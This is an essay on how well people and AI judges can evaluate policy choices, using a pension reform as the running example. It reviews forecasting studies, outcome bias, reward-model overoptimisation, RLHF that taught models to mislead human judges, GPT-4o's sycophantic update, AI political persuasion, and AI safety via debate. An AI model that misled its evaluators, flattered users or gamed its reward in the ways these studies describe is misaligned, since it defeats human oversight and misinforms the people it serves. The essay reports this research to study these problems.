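Lenman's problem concerns effects over centuries. A pension analyst mostly needs to look ahead 5 to 30 years, and there is some evidence about how well people do that. In the 1980s and 1990s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected probability forecasts from political experts, mostly about events up to five years away, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts struggled to beat people from other fields who forecast the same events. When forecasting leadership turnover, policy changes or the state of the economy, they also struggled to beat a simple rule that assumed things would keep happening as often as before. Tetlock rejects the common summary that the book showed experts do no better than dart-throwing chimps.

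*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 turned out. In both years, forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that borders would change or regions would secede. Some of the 25-year forecasts could not be scored until 2022. Each score was the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so 0 is perfect and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

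On nuclear weapons, experts averaged 0.034 and non-experts 0.057. When experts said a country was more likely than not to go nuclear within a given period, it didn't 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. On borders, experts had no advantage, averaging 0.097 against non-experts' 0.092, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast with distance in time. So knowing a subject sometimes helps people forecast 25 years ahead, but having studied it isn't enough to show that they can.

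Tetlock and colleagues warn against reading too much into these results. There were only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The researchers had also chosen questions about things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a companion article, suggests that most of these questions were probably easier than questions about faster-moving events. Old forecasts that can be scored are also hard to find. Open Philanthropy, a funder that looked into historical long-range forecasts, found that many were too vague to assess, and that even a precise forecast can be impossible to check if nobody recorded the relevant data.

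The pension bill raises both kinds of question. Everyone who will be 68 in 2055 has already been born, so a demographer can forecast the number of pensioners fairly well. Whether employers will hire people of 66 depends on technology, law and fashion, and an expert's forecast may be no better than anyone else's.

A judge can at least check whether a forecast is consistent. A risk of 1% a year means a 63.4% chance of at least one disaster in a century, if the years are independent. The forecasters tended to raise their estimates too little as the period got longer. If a ministry puts the risk of a run on the fund at 1% a year and calls it negligible over 40 years, the analyst can point out that the 40-year risk is 33%, without knowing anything about pension funds.

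A good forecasting record is less reassuring when the danger is a rare catastrophe. The proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, while other forecasters put it at 13%, and the experts scored better because there was no war. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if war had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored worse. A judge who picks forecasters by their record in years without a catastrophe may therefore pick those who think disaster least likely.

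These forecasts also differ from the ones a judge needs. The forecasters predicted what would happen, while the analyst has to predict both what would happen if parliament passed the bill and what would happen if it didn't. At most one of those two predictions can be checked against what happens.

### Scoring a plan by reading it

People rarely score a set of plans, carry them all out and score them again. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this with research ideas about language models. Their experiment concerns research, not ethics, but it tests whether expert readers can tell which plans will work.

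The 43 ideas came from an earlier study, in which expert reviewers had scored them as written proposals. Human researchers wrote 19 of them, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote the other 24. Si and colleagues randomly assigned each idea to a researcher, who spent about 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper on the results. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the papers on similar scales from 1 to 10.

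| Average score | Overall, as a proposal | Overall, after being carried out | Effectiveness, as a proposal | Effectiveness, after being carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 | 6.00 | 4.13 |

The AI's ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas when judged as proposals. After the researchers had carried them out, the human ideas scored higher, though by too little to rule out chance. The AI's scores fell significantly more than the human scores on every measure used in both rounds.

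The proposal scores were also poor predictors of which ideas within each group would score well once carried out. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. With so few ideas, the true correlation for human ideas could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. Different reviewers did the two rounds of scoring, and reviewers disagree with each other, which would weaken the correlation even if the proposals contained all the information a perfect judge needed. The researchers also had to change some details, such as replacing human evaluators with an AI to save money, but scores for AI ideas still fell more than scores for human ideas when Si and colleagues excluded those cases.

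Judging by their comments, many reviewers went wrong by scoring a proposal as if its experiments would succeed. They wrote that the idea would be exciting if it worked. In terms of the formula, they reported the value u of a future in which it worked and neglected the probability p of that future. The reviewers also seldom mentioned missing comparisons or high running costs, which the later reviewers noticed when they read the finished papers. A member of parliament neglects p in the same way by approving a bill because it would be good if employers hired older workers, without considering how likely they are to do so.

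Comparing two ideas was also hard. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave experts 45 pairs of research ideas and asked which idea in each pair had done better on a set of standard tests. Five experts judged each pair, and their majority was right on 22 of the 45 (48.9%). On average, each expert agreed with the majority 75% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time, so the experts' agreement is weak evidence that they shared a standard.

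The outcomes were somewhat predictable. Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on 6,000 pairs with known winners and let it search earlier papers. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right, and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Untrained models did no better than chance on the larger set. A judge who has learned from thousands of scored examples can therefore tell something about whether a plan will work by reading it.

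Political plans may be harder to judge than these research ideas, because research has fairly clear measures of success and produces results within months. But they may also be easier, because a research idea is supposed to be new, while most pension bills adjust a scheme that has existed for decades, and other countries have often tried something similar. A parliament that raises the retirement age from 65 to 68 has more evidence to draw on than the reviewers had.

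### Faults visible in the act

An analyst can find some faults in a bill with hardly any foresight, because they don't depend on future facts such as the birth rate in 2050. Suppose the government promised five years ago that nobody over 55 would lose pension rights, and clause 12 of the bill cuts the pensions of people who were 60 when it made the promise. The analyst can find the broken promise by comparing the two texts. It takes just as little foresight to find fault with a clause that denies pensioners a hearing before the state stops their payments, or with a plan to confiscate one minority's savings.

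Judging a choice generally takes as much foresight as making one. The main exception is that a judge can reject a choice for a visible fault, such as a broken promise, without predicting its consequences. But a bill that breaks no promises may still bankrupt the fund, so a judge who looks only for visible faults can't confirm that a choice is good. The ministry can check its own promises too, so looking for these faults gives the judge little advantage, but the check is easy enough to rely on.

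How much the exception covers depends on the judge's moral views. Someone who thinks the state must never break such a promise can reject the bill at clause 12. Someone who thinks the state may break a promise to prevent something much worse still needs the forecast, to judge how likely the fund is to collapse if the government keeps its word. Most people probably hold the second view, at least about promises. Fewer would let the state confiscate savings on grounds of religion, even to prevent something much worse.

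Some violations also can't be seen in the text. A rule that grants a full pension only after 45 years of full-time work doesn't mention sex, but it will exclude more women than men if women take more time off to raise children. To find this fault, the analyst needs figures on people's careers and a guess about how those careers will change. She still has to forecast, though much less than she would for the whole bill.

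### Why waiting does not settle the matter

The bill is hard to judge in advance, and passing it to see what happens would not settle the question. Its effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe both. Suppose parliament passes the bill when 12% of pensioners are poor, and by 2055 only 8% are. If growth and immigration would have reduced the figure to 6% anyway, the bill left more pensioners poor. If the figure would otherwise have risen to 15%, the bill did a great deal of good.

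Researchers can estimate parts of this difference. If the new retirement age applies to everyone born after 1 January 1970, they can compare people born in December 1969 with people born a few weeks later, who are otherwise much alike. They can then find out whether the rule kept people in work at 66, but not what the reform did to wages or growth, because both groups live in the same economy. By 2055, the effects of the bill will also be mixed up with those of recessions, amendments by several parliaments, and perhaps an epidemic.

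Even if researchers could work out the effects exactly, different people would be judging them. Voters who have grown up with a retirement age of 68 may think it normal. Today's workers might call that attitude resignation, while the voters of 2055 might say that people in the 2020s were spoilt. Those who lost most, the workers who died at 66 without drawing a pension, won't be alive to judge. If Greaves is right that small delays change which children people conceive, many of the younger voters would never have existed had parliament rejected the bill. It isn't obvious that either generation's verdict should count for more.

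### Voters and disasters

In elections, voters can judge a government's decisions after the fact. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American data on natural disasters, government spending and votes. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but not for spending on preparedness. Governments that want votes therefore have a reason to spend too little on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that every $1 spent on it saves about $15 in future damage.

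The missing comparison would explain this pattern well. A family whose house has flooded knows who paid to repair it. But when a new barrier prevents a flood, the family has to imagine the flood to give the government credit.

But voters may not know what the government spent on preparedness, or what it was for. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports on a later study of voters' attitudes, which traced opposition to a lack of information and to misconceptions about the advantages of preparing over providing relief. Lack of experience with disasters didn't seem to be the reason. It is encouraging that governments can supply information, but the finding also suggests that living through the consequences doesn't teach people what they need to know.

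The voters might also be behaving sensibly, so the pattern in the votes doesn't by itself show that they judge badly. Relief shows how a government treats people in trouble, while a voter who sees a new flood barrier can't easily tell whether it was necessary or was built to enrich a minister's relative. The political scientists Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg have argued that even a reaction to a disaster nobody could control may be rational, since a disaster can reveal how well the government had prepared.

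Other researchers have challenged some of the more colourful findings about voters. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued that people on the New Jersey shore voted against President Woodrow Wilson in 1916 because sharks had killed several swimmers that summer. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall later examined fatal shark attacks throughout American history and found little evidence that they hurt presidents in elections. Healy, Malhotra and Cecilia Mo reported that a local college football team's victory shortly before an election helped the incumbent, but Fowler and Pablo Montagnes replied that this was probably a false positive. Studies of disaster spending also have to estimate small effects on votes from messy historical data.

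Laboratory experiments avoid most of these problems. In *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making*, Gregory Huber, Seth Hill and Gabriel Lenz (2012) had participants receive payments over many rounds from an "allocator", whom they could then keep or replace. The researchers told participants to weigh all rounds equally and gave them a financial incentive to do so. Participants who learned late that they would have to make this choice still gave recent rounds too much weight. The result of a lottery unrelated to the allocator also affected participants' decisions, as did rhetoric that drew attention to recent performance.

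These participants had a much easier task than voters. They saw the whole record, which was a single number per round, and they all wanted the same thing, more money. Writing the numbers down would have solved the problem. Real voters have parties and newspapers to keep a record for them, which could make them better judges than the participants, but those parties and newspapers also supply most of the rhetoric.

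### Bad outcomes of good decisions

Knowing how a decision turned out may also make people worse at judging it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey told students about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to operate. Students who read that the operation succeeded rated the decision as better than those who read that the patient died, although the doctor had known the same things in both cases. The students understood that they had all the information the doctor had, and those asked generally agreed that the outcome shouldn't count.

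If 100 doctors made this decision, about 92 could expect praise and 8 blame for the same reasoning. A supervisor who rewards and punishes doctors by outcome encourages them to avoid any operation whose failure people would notice, including ones that most patients would want.

Outcomes matter as evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A patient's death, for example, might reveal that the surgeon had missed something. But a single outcome is usually weak evidence. Suppose well-designed pension reforms succeed 70% of the time and badly designed ones 50% of the time, and an analyst thinks a particular reform is equally likely to be either. Seeing it succeed should raise her confidence that it was well designed from 50% to only 58%. To tell good designers from bad ones with reasonable confidence, she would need to see the results of about 40 separate reforms by the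 same people, and few ministers get to attempt even two.

### When feedback can train a judge

Doctors, firefighters and chess players do learn from outcomes. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting experts' mistakes, while Gary Klein studied the successful intuitions of firefighters and nurses. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting such judgements. The environment has to be regular enough for observable cues to predict what happens, and people need long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn those cues. Fire commanders and chess players meet both conditions. Stock pickers and long-term political forecasters generally don't, and Kahneman and Klein warn that such people's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

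A pension analyst may see three or four large reforms in her career and retire before the results of most of them are in. She also gets no feedback on the bills she helps to defeat. A bail judge sees hundreds of cases a year, but his feedback is also incomplete. He finds out if someone he released commits a crime, but never what the people he kept in jail would have done if released.

Machines need feedback too, and Wen and colleagues could train their model because conference papers record which of two methods did better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models for the same kind of task, using results from public leaderboards. Training a model to judge pension reforms this way would take thousands of pairs of reforms, each labelled to show which was better. There haven't been that many reforms, and people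 would disagree about the labels.

Feedback also improves mainly one half of the judgement. An analyst who follows what happens to roofers after a reform can learn how many of them are out of work at 66. This improves her p, and may correct her idea of what unemployment at that age is like. But she can't learn from any outcome how much a roofer's lost year should count against a young worker's higher contributions. If good policies are those that suitable judges would endorse, then widespread regret is a kind of feedback about u, but it is slow, and people may stop regretting a reform because they have got used to it.

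### Problems with no final test

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the planners Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued that social policy consists largely of "wicked" problems, meaning tricky rather than evil ones. A chess problem or an equation is "tame" because it's clear when someone has solved it. Wicked problems have no definitive formulation, and people judge their solutions as good or bad rather than true or false. There is also no rule for deciding when the work is finished, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience.

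Rittel and Webber argue that a wicked problem has no immediate or ultimate test of a solution, because every solution has consequences over a long period, and later ones may outweigh all the earlier ones. The verdict on the pension reform could easily depend on when people judge it. In 2035 it might look like a failure, because many people of 66 can't find work. In 2045 it might look like a success, because employers have adapted and the fund is sound. In 2060 it might look like a failure again, because too few people had time to care for their elderly parents.

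Every attempt also has lasting consequences. A programmer can run faulty code, watch it crash and try again, but a motorway changes a city whether or not it was a good idea, and tearing it down is another large project with its own consequences. If parliament decides in 2055 that a retirement age of 68 was too high, it can lower the age for future workers, but it can't give three years back to people who have already worked until 68.

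Rittel and Webber probably made the contrast too sharp. After seeing the results, nearly everyone came to agree on some political questions, such as whether to vaccinate against smallpox or take lead out of petrol. Those policies had huge effects, researchers could trace the effects to their causes, and hardly anyone wants children to have smallpox or lead poisoning. A moderate pension reform that leaves some people better off and others worse off is harder to judge, because its effects are smaller and harder to trace, and people disagree about whether they are good.

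A parliament can make its later judgement somewhat more reliable by writing the test into the law. The bill might require an independent office to report in 2040 on poverty among pensioners and employment at 66, and to compare both with forecasts the ministry published before the vote. Nobody could then pick the measures or the date to suit the result, and the ministry would have a reason to forecast carefully. The office would still have to estimate what would have happened without the reform, and the members of parliament who read its report would still have to decide whether the gains outweighed the harms.

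## When a choice was made to win approval

A ministry that wants its pension bill passed can, without lying to the analyst, draft 100 versions, estimate how she would score each one, and send her the version with the highest estimate. But that version is not a typical draft, so a good record of judging typical drafts may be weak evidence of how well she will judge it.

Her score is only a proxy for the bill's quality, so a draft can score highly because it is good or because she overrates it. Picking the top-scoring draft favours both good drafts and overrated ones. Suppose she checks the fund's deficit in 2050 carefully but never looks past that year. This does little harm with ordinary drafts, because those with a small deficit in 2050 are usually sound in 2060 too. But out of thousands of drafts, the one with the smallest deficit in 2050 may have achieved it by putting off its largest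 costs until 2051. Training an AI system on a reward model's scores involves the same kind of selection.

### The best of a hundred

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, give a simple model of this selection. Every draft has a true quality and a score from the judge. Both follow bell curves, and both are measured in standard deviations from the average draft. The correlation between them is ρ, which is 1 for a perfect judge. If someone picks the highest-scoring of N drafts, its true quality is on average

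ρ · E[max of N]

where E[max of N] is the average value of the highest of N scores. For N = 100 this is about 2.5. If ρ is 0.5, the chosen draft looks 2.5 standard deviations better than average but is really only about 1.25 better.

True quality can be written as ρP + √(1 − ρ²)·Z, where P is the judge's score and Z is everything about the draft that her score doesn't measure. Whoever picks the draft looks only at P, and Z is independent of P, so the chosen draft's Z is zero on average and its expected quality is ρP.

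More drafts can make up for a poor judge. A perfect judge who picks the best of 4 drafts gains about 1.03, and a judge with ρ = 0.5 needs about 31 drafts to gain as much. When the perfect judge chooses from a very large number of drafts, N, the weaker judge needs close to N to the power 1/ρ², which here is N⁴. Reddy and Karmakar found that for N between 4 and 16, this formula overstated the number of drafts needed by a factor of 8 to 24.

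An analyst who knew her own ρ could correct for the selection, but nobody can measure ρ for pension bills. In this model she would only have to halve every score, however many drafts the ministry had tried. Halving doesn't change which draft comes first, but it can change whether a draft meets a fixed standard. If a bill has to be 2 standard deviations above average, the top-scoring draft of the 100 passes on its raw score but fails once she halves it.

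In the model, a longer search never makes the chosen draft worse on average, as long as ρ is above zero. With ρ = 0.5, the true gain rises from 1.25 for 100 drafts to 1.62 for 1,000 and 1.93 for 10,000. The ministry's search for approval would improve the bill, but by less than it seemed to.

### Why the true quality can fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, because human ratings are expensive. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's labels, then selected answers that the proxy models scored highly. At first both scores rose, but then the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising.

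For picking the best of n answers, they found that the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers differ from the system's usual ones. It is the square root of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly with n. The constant α is the early rate of gain, and β is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the best n would be about 1,400, and a larger n would lower the gold score. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the system itself, gave a curve of a similar shape.

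The two results differ because they involve different kinds of error. Reddy and Karmakar model the judge's errors as independent noise, as common among the best-looking drafts as among the worst, so a higher score always means a better draft on average. Gao and colleagues think the decline they found came mainly from answers unlike any the proxy had learned from. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training examples, the proxy would learn to reward length. Selection would then produce answers far longer than any of those examples, and at that length the extra words would no longer help.

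A small change to the simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose one draft in a thousand has a flaw that the analyst likes, such as the costs that begin in 2051. A flawed draft outscores every sound one, but its true quality is 3 standard deviations below average. For the sound drafts, ρ is still 0.5.

| Drafts tried | True gain if no draft is flawed | True gain if one in a thousand is |
|---|---|---|
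| 10 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | −1.30 |

Someone who tested the analyst on 50 random drafts would have a 95% chance of never seeing the flaw. She is a decent judge of drafts chosen at random, but not of a draft chosen from a thousand because she likes it best.

A fall isn't inevitable. Reddy and Karmakar acknowledge that their formula predicts only a slower climb. They tested selection on short computer programs whose true quality they could find by running them. In a small test, a crude judge that looked only at which operations a program contained did best with about 512 candidates and much worse with 2,048. In a richer test, a similar judge's results levelled off, while a stronger judge's kept improving up to 4,096 candidates. They also found that ρ can be a poor guide to how well a judge selects. One judge with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of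 what a perfect judge would have, while an AI judge with a correlation of only 0.12 achieved 74% in a different test. Selection depends on how well a judge ranks the candidates near the top, which an overall correlation may not show.

An AI judge can badly overrate work even when nobody intends to deceive it. Reddy and Karmakar took 32 honest attempts at each programming task and picked the one that the judge overrated most. On average, the judge scored these attempts 0.53 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers needed the true scores to find them, so the result shows that badly overrated work occurs naturally, but not how often selecting work for the judge's approval would pick it. They also told an AI to write subtly faulty code that would fool the judge, but most of that code was correct, so the test is weak evidence about deliberate deception.

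### More ratings and fresh ratings

Training the proxy on more ratings helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons that trained the reward model and K is a limit on how far the system may move from its original answers. When the ratings are the bottleneck, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M and raises the gain by only 41%. They recommend letting K grow in step with log M, since a higher limit risks over-optimisation and a lower one wastes what the ratings could support. Their experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons and fitted this formula closely.

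*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods that train a system directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for the length of answers didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

Fresh ratings seem more useful than a larger stock of old ones. If developers repeatedly collect verdicts on the system's current answers, the reward model's training data will include the strange answers that selection has produced. In their synthetic tests, Reddy and Karmakar ran the programs that the judge currently ranked highest and retrained the judge on the results. About 300 of these checks improved the judge more than 3,000 checks of random programs did. This advantage did not recur with real code, where the judge was so weak that its top-ranked programs were uninformative.

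For a pension bill, the analyst could look hardest at whatever scored best, and perhaps ask a colleague to search for costs after 2050, but could not try out the bill to learn its true score. New ratings would come from the same people as the old ones, and no number of ratings removes an error that all the raters share. Gao and colleagues say their experiments leave out this problem because the gold model's scores are correct by definition. In practice, there is a second gap between what raters approve and what they would want if they understood it.

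### Wrong answers that people approve

Measuring the second gap requires real people and an answer key. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used both. In a reading task, an AI system chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Human judges had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own examples. The judges earned more for correct verdicts.

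Wen and colleagues compared the systems before and after training them for approval. They trained the reading system in two ways, using either a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments or one trained on the general preferences of chatbot users. They rewarded programs for passing two simple tests that imitated how people check code.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers that judges approved, before and after |
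|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The systems barely got better at the tasks. In the first row, the judges were wrong after training more often than if they had tossed a coin. They were still putting in the effort, using the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the programs after it. When Wen and colleagues trained systems on the answer key instead, the systems gave more correct answers and their mistakes misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the imperfect reward rather than from training itself.

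After training for approval, the programs contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. Judges are otherwise best at spotting such mistakes, so this makes them less effective. An analyst who can spot a broken promise in clause 12 is useful when a ministry is careless, but a ministry that has learned what she looks for will remove the broken promises from its bills and leave other kinds of faults.

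Leike hoped that explanations would make questions with only two possible answers easier to judge, and the judges in the reading task did get explanations. Before training, the system's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, which gave the judges a clue that the answers were wrong. Training for approval made the arguments more consistent without making the answers more accurate.

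The systems were small and are now old, and the time limits were tight. Judges with a whole day might have done much better. But more capable systems may make subtler mistakes even without any training for approval. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 language models checked each other's answers to questions in maths, general knowledge and reasoning, and they missed more of the errors that stronger models made.

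Both studies needed answer keys. If someone repeated Wen and colleagues' experiment with pension bills, they would see approval rise after training. Without an answer key, that rise wouldn't show whether the bills had improved or the judges had been misled.

### Flattering the user

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update went out on 25 April and the company began withdrawing it three days later.

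The update combined several changes. According to *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, a summary on the DeepLearning.AI forum, one was a new reward based on users' feedback, which probably made the model more agreeable by weakening the main reward. The Decoder (2025) reports that OpenAI had given too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up". Tests before the release, including a limited trial with real users, looked good. Some expert testers said the model "felt slightly off", but OpenAI gave their impressions too little weight.

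Because this was an accident rather than an experiment, nobody outside the company can say how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. There was also no set of correct answers to check the update against. People concluded that it was bad because many users disliked it after spending time with it, and because it could plausibly harm someone in distress. On a response-dependent standard, that is a sensible way to find a mistake, since the developers had trained on what users endorsed in the first few seconds and users with more experience endorsed something else. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to training and instructions to steer the model away from flattery, but experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem affects the whole industry and has no easy fix.

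Flattery is harder to correct on questions of value than on questions of fact. Suppose one voter thinks pensioners deserve half the weight in judging a reform and another thinks they deserve 30%. A system trained for approval can call each figure wise and humane, and both voters will give it a thumbs up. A published figure could correct a voter who had been flattered about a mistaken contribution rate, but not one who had been flattered about a weight. If the voters' own values are the only standard, the system hasn't given either of them a wrong answer. It has still made each of them less likely to find out whether they would keep their view after meeting a roofer or a young worker.

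### Persuasion on political questions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with AI systems that tried to persuade them of a stance on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In one part of the study, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. The system then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive.

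Choosing replies in this way made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.2 points. Both effects are small, and leading commercial models became only about 0.6 points more persuasive. Instructions had a larger effect. Telling systems to use plenty of facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies the researchers tried, but it reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% with one version of GPT-4o. The researchers estimate that a model using the most persuasive combination of methods would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate.

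When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive, so the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. Listeners more likely respond to the number of claims, and a system that makes more claims gets more of them wrong. Selecting for persuasiveness can therefore reduce accuracy even if nobody rewards falsehood.

Only the claims, not the policies, had a ground truth. An AI with web search checked the claims, after the researchers had compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. A voter who learns something true about the cost of pensions may be right to change her mind about a policy, so a shift in opinion isn't itself a sign that she has judged badly.

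*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and people persuade listeners. The people included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which policies to argue for, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved listeners 4.6 points further than they did. Professional canvassers did worse than the debaters. In a separate test, the AI raised listeners' donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

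Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies were 294 words long and almost instant, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made it write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Listeners could hardly tell when they were hearing falsehoods. Their sense that the other side had lied or made things up correlated at only 0.05 with the share of its claims that were inaccurate, and they felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. If true and false claims move a judge equally, then how far her view has shifted is little evidence of the bill's merits. Sound values can't protect the factual half of her judgement, the forecast p, from false claims. An opponent who contradicts those claims might protect it, which is part of the idea behind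 debate.

The effects also faded. Among people whom the researchers surveyed again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to about zero. This is somewhat reassuring for elections years away, but less so for a member of parliament who reads 20 pages of fluent argument the day before voting on a pension bill.

Paid volunteers who chat with a stranger for fifteen minutes are in a different position from a professional analyst with a week and a library. The researchers also told these systems to persuade, so the experiments don't show that a system trained for approval would start persuading people unasked. The best evidence that one would is still the study by Wen and colleagues, which used questions with answer keys and none about values. AI persuasion might even leave citizens better informed, as Hackenburg and colleagues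 point out, since much human campaigning is also misleading and some of the models were more accurate than the people they competed with.

### Allowing for what the rater believed

If raters approve bad work because they misunderstand it, developers could try to work out what the raters thought they were approving. Lang and Forré (2025) develop this idea mathematically in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They start from an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball, though sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball. A system that takes this reward at face value learns to hover in front of balls. A system that accounts for the rater's belief that the hand had grasped the ball can infer that the rater values grasping.

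In their model, people value the features of an outcome, and the score is a weighted sum of the features that the rater believes are present. Take a pension bill with two features, the fall in pensioner poverty and the rise in contributions, both in percentage points. The analyst believes that a bill cuts poverty by 4 points and raises contributions by 3, and she scores it at 5. She believes that a second bill changes each by 1 point, and scores it at 1. If v is the value she puts on a point of poverty reduction and c is the value she puts on a point of contributions, then

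4v + 3c = 5 and v + c = 1

so v = 2 and c = −1. Now suppose the first bill really cuts poverty by only 1 point. By her own values it is worth 2 − 3 = −1, and she would reject it if she knew. A system that had learned only from her score of 5 would go on producing bills like it.

This works only if her beliefs vary enough. If she thought that every bill raised contributions by exactly as much as it cut poverty, developers could infer v + c from her scores, but not v or c alone. Lang and Forré work out exactly when this ambiguity disappears. Roughly, the combinations of features that the rater believes she has seen must span all those that can really occur. They also show that developers don't need a perfect account of the rater's beliefs, as long as their model of those beliefs is flexible enough to include the true one. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations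 of large AI systems. The work is theoretical and includes no experiments.

This remedy is attractive for value-laden choices because it corrects the analyst's mistakes about facts without overruling her values. But somebody still has to know that the bill cuts poverty by 1 point and not 4, and that requires the same forecast that made the bill hard to judge.

Interpreting her score also requires knowing what she believes. A score of 5 fits an analyst who thinks the bill cuts poverty by 4 points and values each at 2. It also fits one who knows the bill cuts poverty by 1 point and values that point at 8. The first analyst is mistaken about the bill, while the second cares a great deal about poor pensioners. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone can't separate people's values from their errors, even with a preference for simpler explanations. Developers could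 ask her what she expects the bill to do, but her answer may be unreliable, since the Swedish volunteers defended answers they had never given.

Lang and Forré also assume that the rater has fixed values for the method to recover. But a producer who seeks approval may change the rater's values as well as her beliefs. If the ministry's arguments contained no false claims but led the analyst to care less about roofers, her scores would match her beliefs perfectly, and the method would recover the values the ministry had persuaded her to hold.

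## Debate and the division of a value question into parts

The ministry would find it harder to mislead the analyst if someone equally well informed were trying to expose its errors. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems in this way on questions that people can't judge directly. Two systems receive the same question, and each chooses its own answer, which may match the other's. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and then a human judge decides which gave more true and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each does best by finding flaws in the other's case.

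### How a debate shrinks a question

Suppose two debaters disagree about what the pension bill would cost over 32 years on the ministry's published assumptions. One says 40 billion, and its opponent says that is too low. The first debater must then split its total, say into 18 billion for the first sixteen years and 22 billion for the rest. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. After five such splits, they disagree about a single year. The analyst checks that each pair of halves adds up to the total that was split, and goes through one year's accounts instead of 32. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below some huge limit, where the judge only has to add, subtract and test whether one number is prime.

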